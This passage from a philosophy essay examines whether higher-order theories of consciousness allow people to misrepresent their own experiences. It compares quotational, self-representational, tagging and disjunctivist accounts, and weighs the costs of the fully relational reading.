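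If Carruthers is right about the stockings, some shoppers were aware of themselves as having made a judgement that they never made. A defender of the fully relational reading would have to say they had no conscious judgement. That claim is much easier to accept than the corresponding one about colour or pain. A shopper who silently says to herself "this one is finer" has a conscious experience of inner speech, and may have a conscious perception of the fabric too. It is not obvious that her experience would lack anything without a judgement behind the words.

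The shocks would be a more serious problem if there were better evidence that people had misjudged a pain they were feeling. On a strict version of the reading, a mild pain that someone mistook for a severe one would not be conscious at all. On Wilberg's version, it would be conscious as a pain but not as a pain of any particular intensity, even though the person might say exactly how much it hurt.

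## Theories that build the match into the conscious state

The fully relational reading requires a higher-order thought to match its target, but it does not explain what would make the two match. Rosenthal noted that a theorist could stipulate that they always do. Some philosophers have tried to explain the match instead of stipulating it, by making the thought and its target parts of a single state in the hope that the parts would then have to match.

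Gennaro and Kriegel each developed a theory of this kind, and the theory that Carruthers once held had a similar aim. Picciuto argued in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought* (2011) that none of these theories deals adequately with error. He proposed that a conscious state contains the perception it is about, much as a quotation contains someone's words, as did Coleman in *Quotational higher-order thought theory* (2015). Lau's recent theory limits error differently, by giving the higher-order state very little to be wrong about.

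| Theory | What joins the higher-order part to the perception | Can the higher-order part misdescribe the perception? | Can there be an experience without a first-order state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gennaro | Membership of one complex state | Only a separate requirement excludes it | No |
| Carruthers (former view) | The perception's availability to other systems | Perhaps | No |
| Kriegel | Integration, perhaps through synchronised firing | Yes | Kriegel thinks not, but Coleman disagrees |
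| Picciuto and Coleman | The thought contains the perception | No | No |
| Lau | A tag that marks the perception as real | Only about whether it is real | Possibly a bare sense of seeing |

### Two states counted as one

On Gennaro's theory, a conscious perception of a leaf consists of the perception and an unconscious higher-order thought about it. The conscious state exists only if both parts exist and stand in the right relation, so a higher-order thought about a perception that doesn't exist makes nothing conscious.

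According to Picciuto, Kriegel objected that Gennaro merely chooses to regard two states as one. Someone could just as easily regard a woman's perception of a leaf and her memory of breakfast as a single state. Gennaro has suggested that feedback loops in the brain connect the parts. But a loop might connect a perception of a circle with a thought that describes it as a perception of a square, and Picciuto finds nothing in Gennaro's account of how the parts are related that would prevent this.

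Gennaro adds a separate requirement that the concepts in the thought match the perception. Coleman calls this requirement ad hoc, because nothing in the nature of the two parts calls for it. A matching requirement need not be suspicious if we can explain why a mismatch fails, as a locksmith can explain why the wrong key won't turn a lock. Gennaro has no comparable explanation of what goes wrong when a woman sees green and thinks that she is seeing yellow.

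Coleman also finds a tension in Gennaro's account of frightened dental patients. Gennaro thinks the third-order thought involved in introspection can occur without a first-order pain. The patient then mistakes her own higher-order thought for a pain, and her experience is indistinguishable from real pain. Coleman asks why one higher-order thought could not produce such an experience if two can. Gennaro could answer that introspection at least has an existing target, the higher-order thought. But describing a thought as a pain is a much bigger mistake than describing green as yellow, so he would be allowing an experience to depend on a mismatch in introspection but not in ordinary perception.

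### Being available to a mind-reading system

Carruthers thought it implausible that the brain would represent every detail of a perception a second time. On his former theory, a perception is conscious if it is available to the mind-reading system, the capacity people use to attribute mental states to themselves and others, even if that system produces no thought about it. Carruthers also held that what a state represents depends partly on how other systems can use it, so availability gives the perception a second content. A perception of green comes to represent both green and seeming green.

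This excludes empty thoughts, because only an existing perception can be available, but it may not exclude mismatches. Picciuto points out that the mind-reading system might misuse a perception, for instance by treating a perception of green as one of yellow. Carruthers could have replied that a perception's content depends on how the system normally uses perceptions of that kind, so a single error would not change it. The woman's experience would then still be like seeing green, but she might sincerely think it was like seeing yellow.

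The more serious objections concern availability itself. Weisberg (2020), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, observes that a person can become aware of the feeling in her big toe whenever someone mentions it. Either that availability made the feeling conscious all along, or Carruthers needed to say which kinds of availability count. Weisberg also doubts that a mere potential for awareness could make an unconscious state conscious.

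Robert Van Gulick's theory has a similar weakness. He thinks that a perception becomes conscious when the brain recruits it into a global state that many systems can use, and that awareness of the perception is implicit in how this state works. The brain cannot recruit a perception that does not exist. Picciuto accepts that this seems to rule out misrepresentation, but objects that implicit awareness does not explain consciousness. Coleman adds that, for Van Gulick, recruitment changes the perception. If it can turn a perception of green into one of yellow, the woman is right about the perception she now has but wrong about the one the brain recruited.

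### A state that represents itself

The simplest way to guarantee that a higher-order state has a target is to let a state represent itself. Kriegel rejects this simple version because he wants a scientific explanation of representation. Most such explanations require a state to be caused partly by what it represents, and no state can cause itself.

Kriegel therefore divides the conscious state into two parts. One represents the leaf, and the other represents the first part directly and the whole state indirectly, as a painting of the front of a house also represents the house. Kriegel thinks the two parts form a genuine unit, which he calls a complex. A friendship is a complex because it ends if the friends fall out, even though both people survive.

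Kriegel borrows a hypothesis about vision to explain what unites the parts of a conscious state. Different brain areas process a tennis ball's colour, shape and motion, yet a player sees a single ball. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the brain links these features when neurons in those areas fire within milliseconds of each other. Kriegel suggests that synchronized firing in a visual area and a prefrontal area might likewise join a perception to the awareness of it.

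Suppose a woman looks at a green leaf and her visual area represents green, while her prefrontal area represents her as seeing yellow. If the two areas fire together, their representations form one state, because synchrony marks contents as belonging together whether or not they agree. Picciuto makes this objection with a circle and a square, and Rosenthal with red and green. Rosenthal adds that the mismatch does not depend on how many states there are, because a quality and a description of that quality are different properties, even if one state has both. The description can be wrong even if it could not exist without the state it describes.

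Kriegel accepts that such errors are possible. He holds that a person experiences the qualities that the higher-order part attributes to the state, so the woman's experience would be like seeing yellow. Rosenthal gives the same answer, and it brings back the complaint that her perception of green contributes nothing to the experience. According to Coleman, Weisberg concluded in *Same old, same old* (2008) that putting both parts in one state brings a person no closer to the qualities of her perceptions.

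Kriegel still seems to have an advantage with empty thoughts, since a state cannot represent itself unless it exists. Coleman argues that he loses this advantage if the state has parts. An Apple employee who shows a picture of Steve Jobs to represent the company still represents Apple, even if Jobs has just left without her knowing. Similarly, the higher-order part might go on representing the whole state after the perceptual part has disappeared, and on Kriegel's account of experienced qualities, the experience would stay the same.

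The Apple example is not conclusive, because her picture works partly through what her audience already associates with Jobs, and a part of a brain has no audience. But Kriegel needs some reason why the surviving part would not be enough to sustain the experience. He cannot just say that the complex no longer exists, because the question is whether the experience would end with it.

### Quoting a perception

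Each of these theories, except perhaps Van Gulick's, has two contents that might conflict, one in the perception and one in the awareness of it. Picciuto and Coleman remove the second. They adapt a theory that David Papineau proposed in 2002 and later revised, about the concepts people use to think about their own experiences. In Papineau's original version, such a concept consists of a frame, "the experience ___", with an actual experience filling the blank. Picciuto suggests that an unconscious perception can also fill this kind of frame, and that doing so makes the perception conscious.

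Coleman's frame has the form "This state is present: ___". When the woman looks at the leaf, her perception of green fills the blank. The frame contains no colour words, so it cannot describe her perception as yellow. The green in her experience is the green of the perception itself. Without a perception, the frame stays blank and is not a complete thought, just as "She said this:" is not a complete sentence.

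Coleman also considers a perverse frame, "The opposite of this state is here: ___", with a perception of red filling the blank. He thinks this would not make anyone experience green. Similarly, a sign reading "The opposite of this is here" beside a chasm cannot make a visitor see a mountain.

The two theories differ over whether quotation is a kind of representation. Picciuto thinks that the frame refers to the perception, always displays it, and represents it as the person's own. Coleman denies that the frame represents the perception. He argues that anything that stands for the perception comes between it and the person. He compares a higher-order thought in Rosenthal's theory to a velvet sheet with a model rabbit pressed into it from below. An observer learns the rabbit's shape from the bulge, but she sees only velvet.

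Quotation leaves room for other errors. Picciuto thinks that someone waiting for the dentist's drill may mistake a tickle for a pain, because the brain misclassifies the sensation before it becomes conscious. Coleman places the error later, in the person's judgement about the experience. A patient may feel the cold of a needle but classify it as pain because she expects pain, and react accordingly.

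This makes the guarantee much narrower than it first appears. If the woman's conscious experience is like seeing green but she judges that it is like seeing yellow, a scientist could show from her visual system that her judgement is wrong. Only the frame and its contents are safe from error, and these don't include her beliefs or statements about her experience. A quotation theorist can therefore satisfy the fully relational reading without implying that people are incorrigible in any ordinary sense.

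Quotation also makes it harder to explain experiences that are less specific than the perceptions behind them, such as the generic red and blue in Rosenthal's example of the crowd. If the perception itself fills the blank, the experience should include its exact shade. A quotation theorist has to say either that the visual states are coarse or that people experience exact shades but fail to register them in judgement. Wine tasting raises the same issue, and Coleman concedes that he must attribute the taster's new distinctions to concepts in her first-order states.

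### Rosenthal's objections to quotation

Rosenthal doubts that any form of quotation, a device of language, provides a usable model of how a thought might both refer to a perception and show it. When someone writes that "dog" has three letters, the quotation mentions the word, but on standard accounts the word does not contribute its meaning. Direct speech looks more promising because it both refers to someone's words and shows them, but how it does this is itself a puzzle, so it cannot explain how a thought might do the same with a perception.

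Coleman had already argued that linguistic conventions are unnecessary. A picture frame displays the picture inside it, and no convention could make it display a different picture in the gallery. He admits that he has no detailed account of the corresponding mental function and compares his theory to the specification of a science-fiction device. That is a reasonable way to begin, but the claim that error is impossible then depends on a mechanism that nobody has described.

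Rosenthal also thinks that Coleman cannot do without representation. To be aware of herself as seeing green, the woman needs a state that represents her as seeing green, not one that merely contains a perception of green. Coleman could reply that she is aware of the perception without being aware of it as anything in particular. But Weisberg and Rosenthal's version of the transitivity principle requires awareness of oneself as being in the state, and Coleman would be giving up that part, since his frame refers to neither the woman nor seeing.

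The most damaging objection concerns what fills the blank. If a copy of the perception fills it, Rosenthal asks what guarantees that the copy has exactly the same quality as the original. Copying could turn green into yellow, which would be the familiar kind of mismatch. If the perception itself fills the blank, he asks how one perception can belong to both the visual system and a thought.

Coleman suggests that connections from the visual cortex to a prefrontal area might do the embedding, so that the two areas together form one brain state. This avoids copying, but it makes it hard to tell whether one state contains the other or is only connected to it. Kriegel could describe the same two areas as a perception and a separate description of it. To show that the prefrontal activity is a frame, Coleman would need evidence that it carries no information about colour. If experimenters could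 tell from it which colour a person was seeing, the brain would be representing the colour twice.

Finally, Rosenthal questions the motive for quotation. Seeing a table does not put a table in the mind, and he sees no reason why awareness of a perception must contain the perception. He thinks a reliable causal connection is close enough. This is a good answer to the velvet sheet objection, since ordinary sight also works through representations. But even a reliable causal connection allows error, so it does not help someone who accepts the fully relational reading.

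### Tagging a perception as real

According to Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, the brain has to tell whether activity in its sensory areas comes from the outside world, from imagination or memory, or from random noise. Lau proposes that a mechanism, probably in the prefrontal cortex, does this. When the mechanism classifies some sensory activity as a reliable reflection of the world, the person has a conscious perception. This classification works like a tag on the first-order state and doesn't repeat what that state represents.

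A tag of this kind cannot represent green as yellow, because it has no colour content. But unlike a quotation frame, it can be false. If the woman vividly imagines a green leaf and the mechanism tags the result as real, it will seem to her that she is seeing a green leaf. The colour in her experience is the colour in her first-order state, but she mistakes imagining for seeing. The mechanism could also make the reverse error by tagging a real perception as imagination or noise. A tag attached to no sensory activity at all might produce a sense of seeing with no particular content, as in the compromise that Lau and Brown considered for hallucinations.

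It is unclear whether the woman who imagines the leaf is wrong about her own mind. If the tag means "this state is a perception", she is wrong, and a strict version of the fully relational reading implies that her vivid experience is not conscious. On Wilberg's feature-by-feature version, she has a conscious experience of green that is not conscious as seeing. If the tag means "there really is something green out there", her mistake is about the world and is compatible with the fully relational reading, though the tag would then be less obviously a higher-order state. How much error about one's own mind this theory allows therefore depends on what the tag represents, and brain activity alone may not settle that.

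### Whether feedback could secure the match

According to Weisberg, higher-order theorists can either accept that the higher-order state alone determines what experience is like or look for a stronger link between that state and the one it represents. The stronger link may require a state that represents itself. Alternatively, it may require a kind of representation that does not depend on causes, which would make a scientific reduction of consciousness less likely. Either would rule out empty thoughts, but theorists would still have to deal with mismatches.

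A more modest reply appeals to brain structure. Many connections run back from higher brain areas to lower ones, creating loops that may sustain activity in both. A higher-order thought might need continuing signals from the perception it is about. If so, without that perception the thought would not form properly or would soon fade.

This may be true, but it doesn't guarantee a match. A loop takes time to respond, so if the perception suddenly disappeared, the thought would probably outlast it briefly. The signals that sustain a thought also wouldn't necessarily check its accuracy, just as a phone call stays connected however badly the callers misunderstand each other. To exclude mismatches, the loop would have to compare the thought with the perception and break when they differed too much. Any limit it used would raise the same problem of tolerance as the row of patches.

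Weisberg also suspects that the reply misses the point, because critics want to know which state accounts for what the experience is like, even when the two states match. Someone who accepts the fully relational reading can answer that both do. Feedback would then explain why experiences rarely vanish, although this reading allows it.

### When the process that produces the match fails

Kirkeby-Hinrup's argument from corruption applies to all these mechanisms, because loops, synchronised firing, embedding and tagging are all brain processes, and brain processes can go wrong. He distinguishes cases where information changes on its way between or within brain systems from cases where a system receives the right information but processes it badly. A very complex brain has more routes along which information can change, although parallel routes may also protect the information.

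Faulty synchronisation could join a perception of green to a representation of seeing yellow, which on Kriegel's theory would be a conscious state with an error in it. Faulty embedding could leave a frame blank, and quotation theorists would then say that nothing became conscious. A fault in the visual system before embedding might make the woman perceive a green leaf as yellow. She would then be right about her perception and wrong about the leaf. Kirkeby-Hinrup thinks that such early faults may also lead to misrepresentation, but this follows only if a perception of green remains somewhere for her to misrepresent.

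He concentrates on the reply, given by both Gennaro and Wilberg, that a false higher-order state produces no conscious experience. He argues that, as an empirical claim, this means the processes behind consciousness are uniquely fragile, so that any fault destroys the experience. The evidence is against this. For example, carbon monoxide poisoning can leave people with visual agnosia, which impairs what they can make out without ending their visual experience.

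But agnosia does not show that experience survives a mismatch. A patient who cannot recognise a whistle and says that she sees something silver and roundish may be describing her impaired perception correctly. Agnosia would support Kirkeby-Hinrup's conclusion only if the damage left the perception intact and changed just the person's awareness of it.

A defender of the fully relational reading also does not need to claim that the brain processes are fragile. If being conscious consists in a match between two states, then any mismatch removes the consciousness, even if everything else in the brain keeps working. Kirkeby-Hinrup regards this theoretical version of the reply as a stipulation based on an intuition that other philosophers do not share. That is a fair description, but his argument does not show that the intuition is wrong. He gives a good reason to expect false higher-order states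 but does not settle what it is like to have one.

### Illusory awareness as a different kind of state

In *The idols of inner-sense*, Kidd (2014) tries to keep a guarantee of accuracy while admitting that the process can fail. He had earlier argued that illusions about one's own conscious experience are impossible. He now thinks they can occur, partly because of the frightened dental patient and partly because a capacity can get things right only if it can also go wrong. Neither reason is very strong. The dental example has little clinical support, and someone who says "I am speaking" is right even though they cannot be wrong. The argument from corruption is a better reason to accept that such illusions occur.

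Kidd's solution borrows from a theory of perception called disjunctivism. Suppose a man sees a lemon and then a bar of soap carved to look exactly like one. He cannot tell the two experiences apart, but disjunctivists think they may be fundamentally different kinds of state. His experience of seeing the lemon could not have existed without the lemon. Kidd applies this to inner sense, his name for the capacity that makes people aware of their own mental states. When inner sense succeeds, the awareness it produces could not exist without the first-order state it represents, and is therefore accurate. When inner sense fails, the awareness lacks this dependence and may be false.

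He concludes that the capacity is fallible but the states it produces are not. Inner sense can fail, as an archer can miss, but an awareness that depends on a perception of green cannot occur without that perception, just as a shot that hits the target cannot be a miss.

Kidd allows illusory awareness to be conscious, so his view is not the fully relational reading. If the woman sees green while thinking that she sees yellow, her experience may be exactly like that of someone who sees yellow, although it is a state of a different kind. Kidd therefore does not have to say that she has no experience of colour. But a version of Coleman's objection still applies. If illusory awareness is enough for an experience like seeing yellow, it is unclear what a real perception of yellow adds to the experience of someone who has one. Kidd can consistently answer that two states may feel the same for different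 reasons, but he must then explain the illusory experience. The natural explanation is Rosenthal's, that the higher-order state alone determines what the experience is like.

The guarantee may also be only a matter of definition. A mark that looks exactly like a footprint is not one unless a foot made it, but nobody would infer from this that sand has a special connection to feet. Rosenthal could likewise give accurate and illusory awareness different names without changing his theory. Kidd needs the difference to be deeper than this, because he uses it to explain why people can speak with authority about their own experiences.

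## What accepting or rejecting the fully relational reading costs

None of the mechanisms philosophers have proposed for matching higher-order states to their targets gives a convincing reason to think that false higher-order thoughts never occur. The case for the fully relational reading therefore depends on whether it handles such thoughts better than the other two readings. The table compares the three readings on the two thought experiments and the five kinds of reported error. The verdicts assume that the person in each case has a false higher-order thought, and the last column gives the best reason to doubt that assumption.

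| Case | Did anyone measure the first-order state separately? | Fully relational | Existence-only | Non-relational | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing green while thinking one sees red | No need, because the example specifies it | No conscious experience of colour | The perception of green is conscious but misdescribed | Like seeing red | None, by design |
| Thinking one sees red while in no visual state | No need, because the example specifies it | No conscious visual state | No conscious visual state | Like seeing red | None, by design |
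| Pain in a tooth whose nerve is dead or numb | No | No conscious pain | The vibration is conscious but misdescribed as pain | Like being in pain | Expectation produces a real pain |
| Missing a change in a picture | Partly, but in different experiments | No conscious experience of the changed feature | The perception of the new feature is conscious but misdescribed | Like seeing the old feature | People see the new feature without comparing it, or still have a perception of the old one |
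| Blind patients who report seeing | Yes in common Charles Bonnet syndrome, no in Anton's syndrome | No conscious visual state | No conscious visual state | Like seeing what they describe | Surviving visual areas produce hallucinations, or the patient only believes that she sees |
| Reporting stripes that are not there | Only average sensitivity, not the signal on each trial | No conscious experience of stripes | Any visual state is conscious but misdescribed as one of stripes | Like seeing stripes | Noisy signals sometimes resemble the signals that stripes produce |
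| Mistakes about choices, reasons and attitudes | Only earlier choices and answers | No conscious attitude of the kind described | A different attitude, if there is one, is conscious but misdescribed | Like having the attitude | People are wrong about the past or about causes |

In the five real cases, nobody has yet measured a first-order state and shown that the person's awareness of it at that moment was wrong. Psychologists know what the screen displayed, which photograph someone chose or which part of the brain a stroke destroyed, but these facts don't settle what the person's first-order state was. Better measurements tend to support the person's report, as when activity in the visual areas of people with Charles Bonnet syndrome matched the hallucinations they reported.

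The fully relational verdict is much easier to accept in some cases than in others. Few people would tell a dental patient who reports pain that he had no conscious pain, but many would say that a blind man who insists he can see has no visual experience. One reason may be that the blind man walks into furniture, whereas the dental patient winces and asks the dentist to stop. If so, these judgments reflect how well a person's behaviour fits his report and do little to show which reading is right.

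Lau and Brown's three examples come from rare cases of Charles Bonnet syndrome, unattended vision and peripheral vision. They argue that a critic might explain away one of these but not all three at once. But a defender of the fully relational reading does not need a single explanation for all three. The first involves brain damage, the second a readiness to say yes, and the third a general impression of a scene, so it would not be surprising if their explanations differed.

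Still, the number of examples matters. Suppose each of the five kinds of reported error has only a 20 percent chance of including a false higher-order thought. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. They are probably not fully independent, because a general reason to distrust such evidence would count against all five. Even so, weak evidence from several sources is a problem for the view that false higher-order thoughts never occur.

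The fully relational reading allows false higher-order thoughts and denies only that they make anything conscious. To refute it, one would have to show that a false thought came with an experience. The main evidence for an experience is what the person says, and on a higher-order theory her words express her higher-order thought. So an experiment might show that the thought was false without showing whether an experience came with it.

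### Being aware of a state that is really there

The transitivity principle, taken literally, supports the fully relational reading. Rosenthal recently stated it as the requirement that the owner of a conscious state be "in some way aware of being in that state". Nobody can be aware of being late if she is on time. Likewise, the woman who is seeing a green leaf cannot be aware of seeing red, because she is not seeing red. She is not aware of seeing green either, because she does not think she is. So she is not aware of any perception of the leaf's colour, and the principle implies that no such perception is conscious. This argument does not need a separate requirement that higher-order representations be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry's introduction to higher-order theories also suggests that the target state is real, since it says that a representation directed at a mental state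 makes that state conscious.

The argument depends on the wording. Weisberg and Rosenthal's fuller version requires a person to be aware of herself as being in the state, and people can be aware of things as being ways they are not. Marchesi (2021), in *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory*, points out that Rosenthal deliberately uses "aware of" in a sense that does not imply success. For anyone who prefers the ordinary sense, Marchesi offers a simple repair, the fully relational reading, on which a mental state is conscious if and only if its owner has a true thought that she is in it. Marchesi keeps Rosenthal's usage and doubts that the original theory deserves the label "relational", because it never required the first-order state to exist. The fully relational reading is therefore a natural way to understand the transitivity principle, but it is not what Rosenthal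 meant.

Another advantage of the reading is that it fits how people talk about a single state over time. Kidd describes someone with a dull headache all day who is briefly distracted by something exciting. Most people would say that she had the headache all along but stopped feeling it for a while. On the fully relational reading, the same headache is conscious, then unconscious, then conscious again, depending on whether she has a true thought about it.

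Gottlieb (2021), in *The Higher-Order Map Theory of Consciousness*, thinks that asking what makes a particular perception conscious begs the question against non-relational theories. He prefers to ask how consciously experiencing an apple differs from perceiving it unconsciously. This question is fairer, but the non-relational answer to it makes the headache harder to describe. On that answer, the difference when the distraction ends is that a thought about a headache returns, whether or not the headache is still there.

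Giving the first-order state an essential role may also help answer an old objection from Alvin Goldman, who asked why being aware of a mental state should make it conscious when being aware of a rock does not make the rock conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that nobody can be aware of herself as being in a rock state. A person can think that her liver is breaking down bilirubin, but they suggest that she cannot think this in the direct way that consciousness requires.

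Their reply explains why rocks and livers do not meet the conditions, but not why meeting them should produce an experience. A theorist who thinks both states contribute to the experience can add that a perception has a quality, such as redness, and a liver has none. Someone who thinks the higher-order thought would produce the same experience on its own cannot give this answer. The answer also would not obviously cover conscious thoughts, which arguably have no sensory quality.

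The reading also avoids Block's contradiction without positing conscious states that do not exist, since it finds no experience in the empty scenario.

### Speaking with authority about one's own mind

If someone asks a woman how she knows that the President is on holiday, she cannot just repeat that he is. But if they ask how she knows that she has a headache, "Because I have one" seems to be all she can say, and it seems to be enough. Kidd thinks first-person authority amounts to the fact that having a conscious state is all the justification a person needs for believing that she has it.

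Kidd connects this authority with scepticism. Descartes imagined an all-powerful deceiver, and it is fairly easy to suppose that such a being has made all of a person's beliefs about the outside world false. It is much harder to suppose that she is wrong about every experience she is now having, even if she is sometimes wrong about one of them. Kidd argues that theories like Rosenthal's cannot justify treating the two kinds of belief differently:

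1. A person can be aware of herself as being in a state that she is not in.
2. On these theories, her awareness is the same kind of state whether or not it is accurate.
3. So she could have exactly the awareness she has now while a belief based on it was false.
4. So all such beliefs could be false together.

Kidd's last step needs some support, since any ticket in a lottery can lose although they cannot all lose. But the step is probably justified, because Rosenthal's theory treats higher-order thoughts as separate from their targets and does not guarantee that any of these thoughts are accurate.

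Rosenthal can accept the conclusion and still preserve some first-person authority. The deceiver could make a woman wrong about all her first-order states, but she could still be right about what her experience was like, because her higher-order thoughts would determine that. Rosenthal can also explain the intuition away, since he treats common-sense intuitions as data, not self-evident truths. Kidd replies that if another theory explains the same data and also vindicates the intuition, the burden of proof is on the theory that departs from common sense.

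The fully relational reading seems well placed here because it guarantees that people are right about their conscious states. But if the deceiver gave the woman only false higher-order thoughts, she would have no conscious states, though it would still seem to her that she had many. She could be sure that she existed, since her thoughts would need a thinker, but not that she was having any experiences, which few people would think open to doubt.

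A defender could say that she does not have to rule out the deceiver. If she has a headache and a true thought about it, the headache justifies her belief, even if someone with a false thought would say the same thing. This is a reasonable view of justification, and it resembles Macpherson's reply to the worry about zombies. But it makes a person's authority depend on a fact she cannot check, which is not what most people mean when they say they know their own experiences best.

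The fully relational reading still faces another objection about self-knowledge. Goldman argued that if higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious, the theory cannot account for the evidence people automatically have about their conscious states. Requiring the thoughts to be accurate does not make them conscious, so the objection still applies. Marchesi tries to answer it on Rosenthal's behalf.

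### Stipulating that errors never occur

Theorists who dislike false higher-order thoughts could rule them out more simply. Rosenthal notes that higher-order theories do not predict or imply that such thoughts ever occur, so a theorist could just stipulate that they never do. Since this would be so easy, he suspects that critics want a theory that makes the errors impossible without a stipulation, and he says they have not made clear why a theory should have to do that.

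Some critics do not need to answer him. Levine and Neander ask which state determines what an experience is like, and that question would remain even if the two states always matched.

The stipulation Rosenthal describes also differs from the fully relational reading. The stipulation is a claim about how minds work, so a single clear case of a false higher-order thought would refute it. No number of such cases would refute the fully relational reading, because it is a claim about what being conscious consists in. It does, however, need a philosophical reason in its favour.

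In a passage that Berger quotes, Nagel says of experience that "moving from appearance to reality seems to make no sense". If he is right, there is no gap between seeming to have an experience and having one. That would be a reason to rule out errors about experience, but also a reason to reject the fully relational reading, on which it can seem to someone that she is having an experience of red when she is not. Rosenthal disputes Nagel's claim, because he thinks the higher-order state is the reality of consciousness and its content is the appearance. Yet on Rosenthal's theory, anyone to whom it seems in the right way that she is having an experience of red really is having one, so his theory preserves more of Nagel's intuition than the fully relational reading does.

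### Being wrong about whether one is conscious

The most serious problem with the fully relational reading is that someone who adopts it to avoid mistakes about experience ends up with a bigger mistake. The woman in the earlier example is looking at a green leaf and thinks that she is seeing red. If her thought determines what her experience is like, she is wrong about her perception but right about her experience. If her perception determines it, she is wrong about what the experience is like but right that she is having one. On the fully relational reading, she is wrong to think that she is having any experience of the leaf's colour.

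A defender can reply that the higher-order thought is only that she is seeing red, not that her seeing is conscious, so she makes the bigger mistake only if she reflects on her experience or someone asks her about it. That is true, but an everyday question could prompt the mistake. If a friend asked whether the leaf looked any colour to her, she would say yes, and on this reading her answer would be false if it meant that she was having an experience of colour.

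Weisberg and Rosenthal raise a related objection to Kriegel, who also denies that there is a conscious state in the empty scenario. They argue that even if a theorist withholds the name "conscious state", the woman is still aware of herself as being in one. By the transitivity principle, that should be enough for there to be something it is like for her, and a theorist who denies this has to say what is missing.

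A defender of the fully relational reading can answer that the missing element is truth, which can matter without changing the thought. Two travellers on different trains may both believe that their train leaves at nine, though only one of them is right. But being right about a departure time need not feel any different from being wrong about it. If an accurate higher-order thought differed from a false one only in this way, it would be unclear why the difference should determine whether a person has an experience.

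The defender's best answer is that only the woman with the accurate thought also has the matching perception, which may contribute something to the experience that a thought cannot. Jesse Mulder's 2016 objection to the higher-order thought theory would support this answer. He argued that the theory seems unable to explain how higher-order thoughts make things seem a certain way to a person. Berger, in *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists*, replies that it can. If Mulder is right, a false higher-order thought may produce only a belief about oneself, and the woman with the false thought may be as mistaken as the fully relational reading implies. But the defender would still have to explain how a perception and a thought together produce an experience that neither can produce alone.

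### When awareness and perception come apart

Rosenthal thinks a strength of higher-order theories is that they explain how a person's mental life appears to her separately from what her perceptions do. He applies this to blindsight, in which people perceive things without being aware of them, and to cases where people don't notice changes in pictures.

The fully relational reading explains blindsight in the same way as Rosenthal's theory. It can also explain everything people say and do when their awareness of their own mental states is wrong, because it attributes to them the same perceptions and higher-order thoughts. It gives up only the claim that they experience what they report.

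Rosenthal's theory has the simpler condition for an experience, which is a suitable thought. The fully relational reading adds that the thought must be true. This makes no difference to anything a psychologist could record, so reports, reaction times and brain scans cannot easily favour either reading. Adding a condition with no recordable effect counts against the fully relational reading, but not decisively, because the two readings still differ on matters people care about, such as whether a frightened dental patient is in conscious pain.

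Sperling's 1960 experiment shows how a defender might avoid this problem. People who briefly saw twelve letters had the impression of seeing them all clearly, but could name only about four. If a cue immediately after the letters disappeared told them which to report, they could name any four. Lau and Brown suggest that the higher-order state represents a person as vividly seeing all twelve letters without specifying what they are, so the experience seems richer than the higher-order state is.

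The effect of the cue suggests that the visual system briefly held information about all twelve letters, so people may have been right that they were seeing them all. Lau and Brown accept that people had some representations of the letters but doubt that these stayed conscious during the delay. On the fully relational reading, a representation of a letter is conscious for as long as the person has a suitable true thought about seeing that letter. If people had such thoughts about all the letters until the cue, Sperling's result involves no error. The result would be a problem for this reading only if people seemed to themselves to see letters that their visual systems had not registered.

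### A false experience or a false memory of one

Dennett discussed an experiment in which a green circle flashes on a screen and then a red one flashes a short distance away. People report seeing one circle that moves and turns from green to red on the way. The brain cannot add the change of colour until it has registered the red circle, so there are two possible explanations. People may consciously see two still circles and then misremember them as one moving circle. Or they may register the two circles unconsciously, so that their first conscious experience is of a moving circle.

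Dennett argued that no evidence could show which explanation is right. When a person introspects, she finds only the belief that she saw a moving circle, and she cannot tell from this belief whether it came from a false memory or a false experience. A brain scan might show what each state represented and when it occurred, but not which states were conscious. Dennett concluded that there is no fact about her experience beyond what she believes about it.

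Rosenthal thinks the higher-order thought theory can supply the missing fact. Mandik argues that it can do so only on a relational reading, because the woman's higher-order thought may be the same on both explanations. In each, she thinks she is seeing a circle that moves and changes colour. The explanations differ in what this thought is about.

| Explanation | What her higher-order thought is about | Does it describe its target correctly? |
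|---|---|---|
| False memory | Her accurate perceptions of two still circles | No |
| False experience | Her inaccurate perception of a moving circle | Yes |

If the content of the thought determines everything about her consciousness, its target makes no difference, and the two explanations describe the same conscious life. Mandik concludes that the non-relational reading becomes a version of Dennett's view, on which nobody can have a conscious experience without believing that she has it.

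His version of the false memory fits the existence-only reading better than the fully relational one. The thought misdescribes the woman's perceptions of the still circles but still makes them conscious. On the fully relational reading, it could not make them conscious as perceptions of still circles. That reading still separates the false memory from the false experience, because only the woman with the false experience consciously experiences motion. But to explain how the woman with the false memory consciously experienced still circles, a defender has to suppose that she had accurate higher-order thoughts about her perceptions before the false one.

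Rosenthal too can tell the cases apart when there are earlier thoughts. Suppose a woman first thinks that she is seeing a still green circle, then that she is seeing a still red one, and finally that she saw a single moving circle. On the non-relational reading, she had two accurate experiences and then a false memory. If she had thought only that she was seeing a moving circle, she would have had one false experience.

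Mandik's argument therefore applies only where the higher-order thoughts are the same throughout. He does not need more than that, because Dennett also accepted that some false memories differ from false experiences, especially over longer periods. The argument still raises a problem for Rosenthal, but mostly about what happens within a fraction of a second.

The choice between the readings would matter more if similar cases lasted longer, such as when a woman doesn't notice that a mug in a picture has changed from red to green. If she briefly thought of herself as seeing a green mug and then reported a red one, she may have misremembered on either reading. If she thought throughout that she was seeing red, then on the non-relational reading her experience was like seeing red, while on the fully relational reading that depends on whether she still had a perception of red.

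### The price of rejecting the reading

Anyone who rejects the fully relational reading has to accept that people can be wrong about their own conscious states. The other drawbacks depend on which view they adopt instead.

On the existence-only reading, the theorist could say that the perception determines what the experience is like. A scientist who measured the woman's visual state could then tell her that the leaf looked green to her, and she would be wrong to disagree. The theorist would also need to distinguish misdescribed targets from missing ones, a distinction Rosenthal considers arbitrary.

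The non-relational reading leaves the person as the authority on what her experience is like, but the higher-order thought then has to produce the whole experience by itself. Gottlieb, who asks what supporters of the reading should say but does not argue for it, thinks a thought structured like a sentence cannot do this. Someone in Times Square on a busy night seems to see a great many things at once, each with a precise colour, shape and position, and a sentence-like thought about all of them would be enormously long. Gottlieb attributes the limit of visual working memory, about three or four items, to its sentence-like format, and he sees no reason to think people could have far more complex thoughts of the same kind without noticing.

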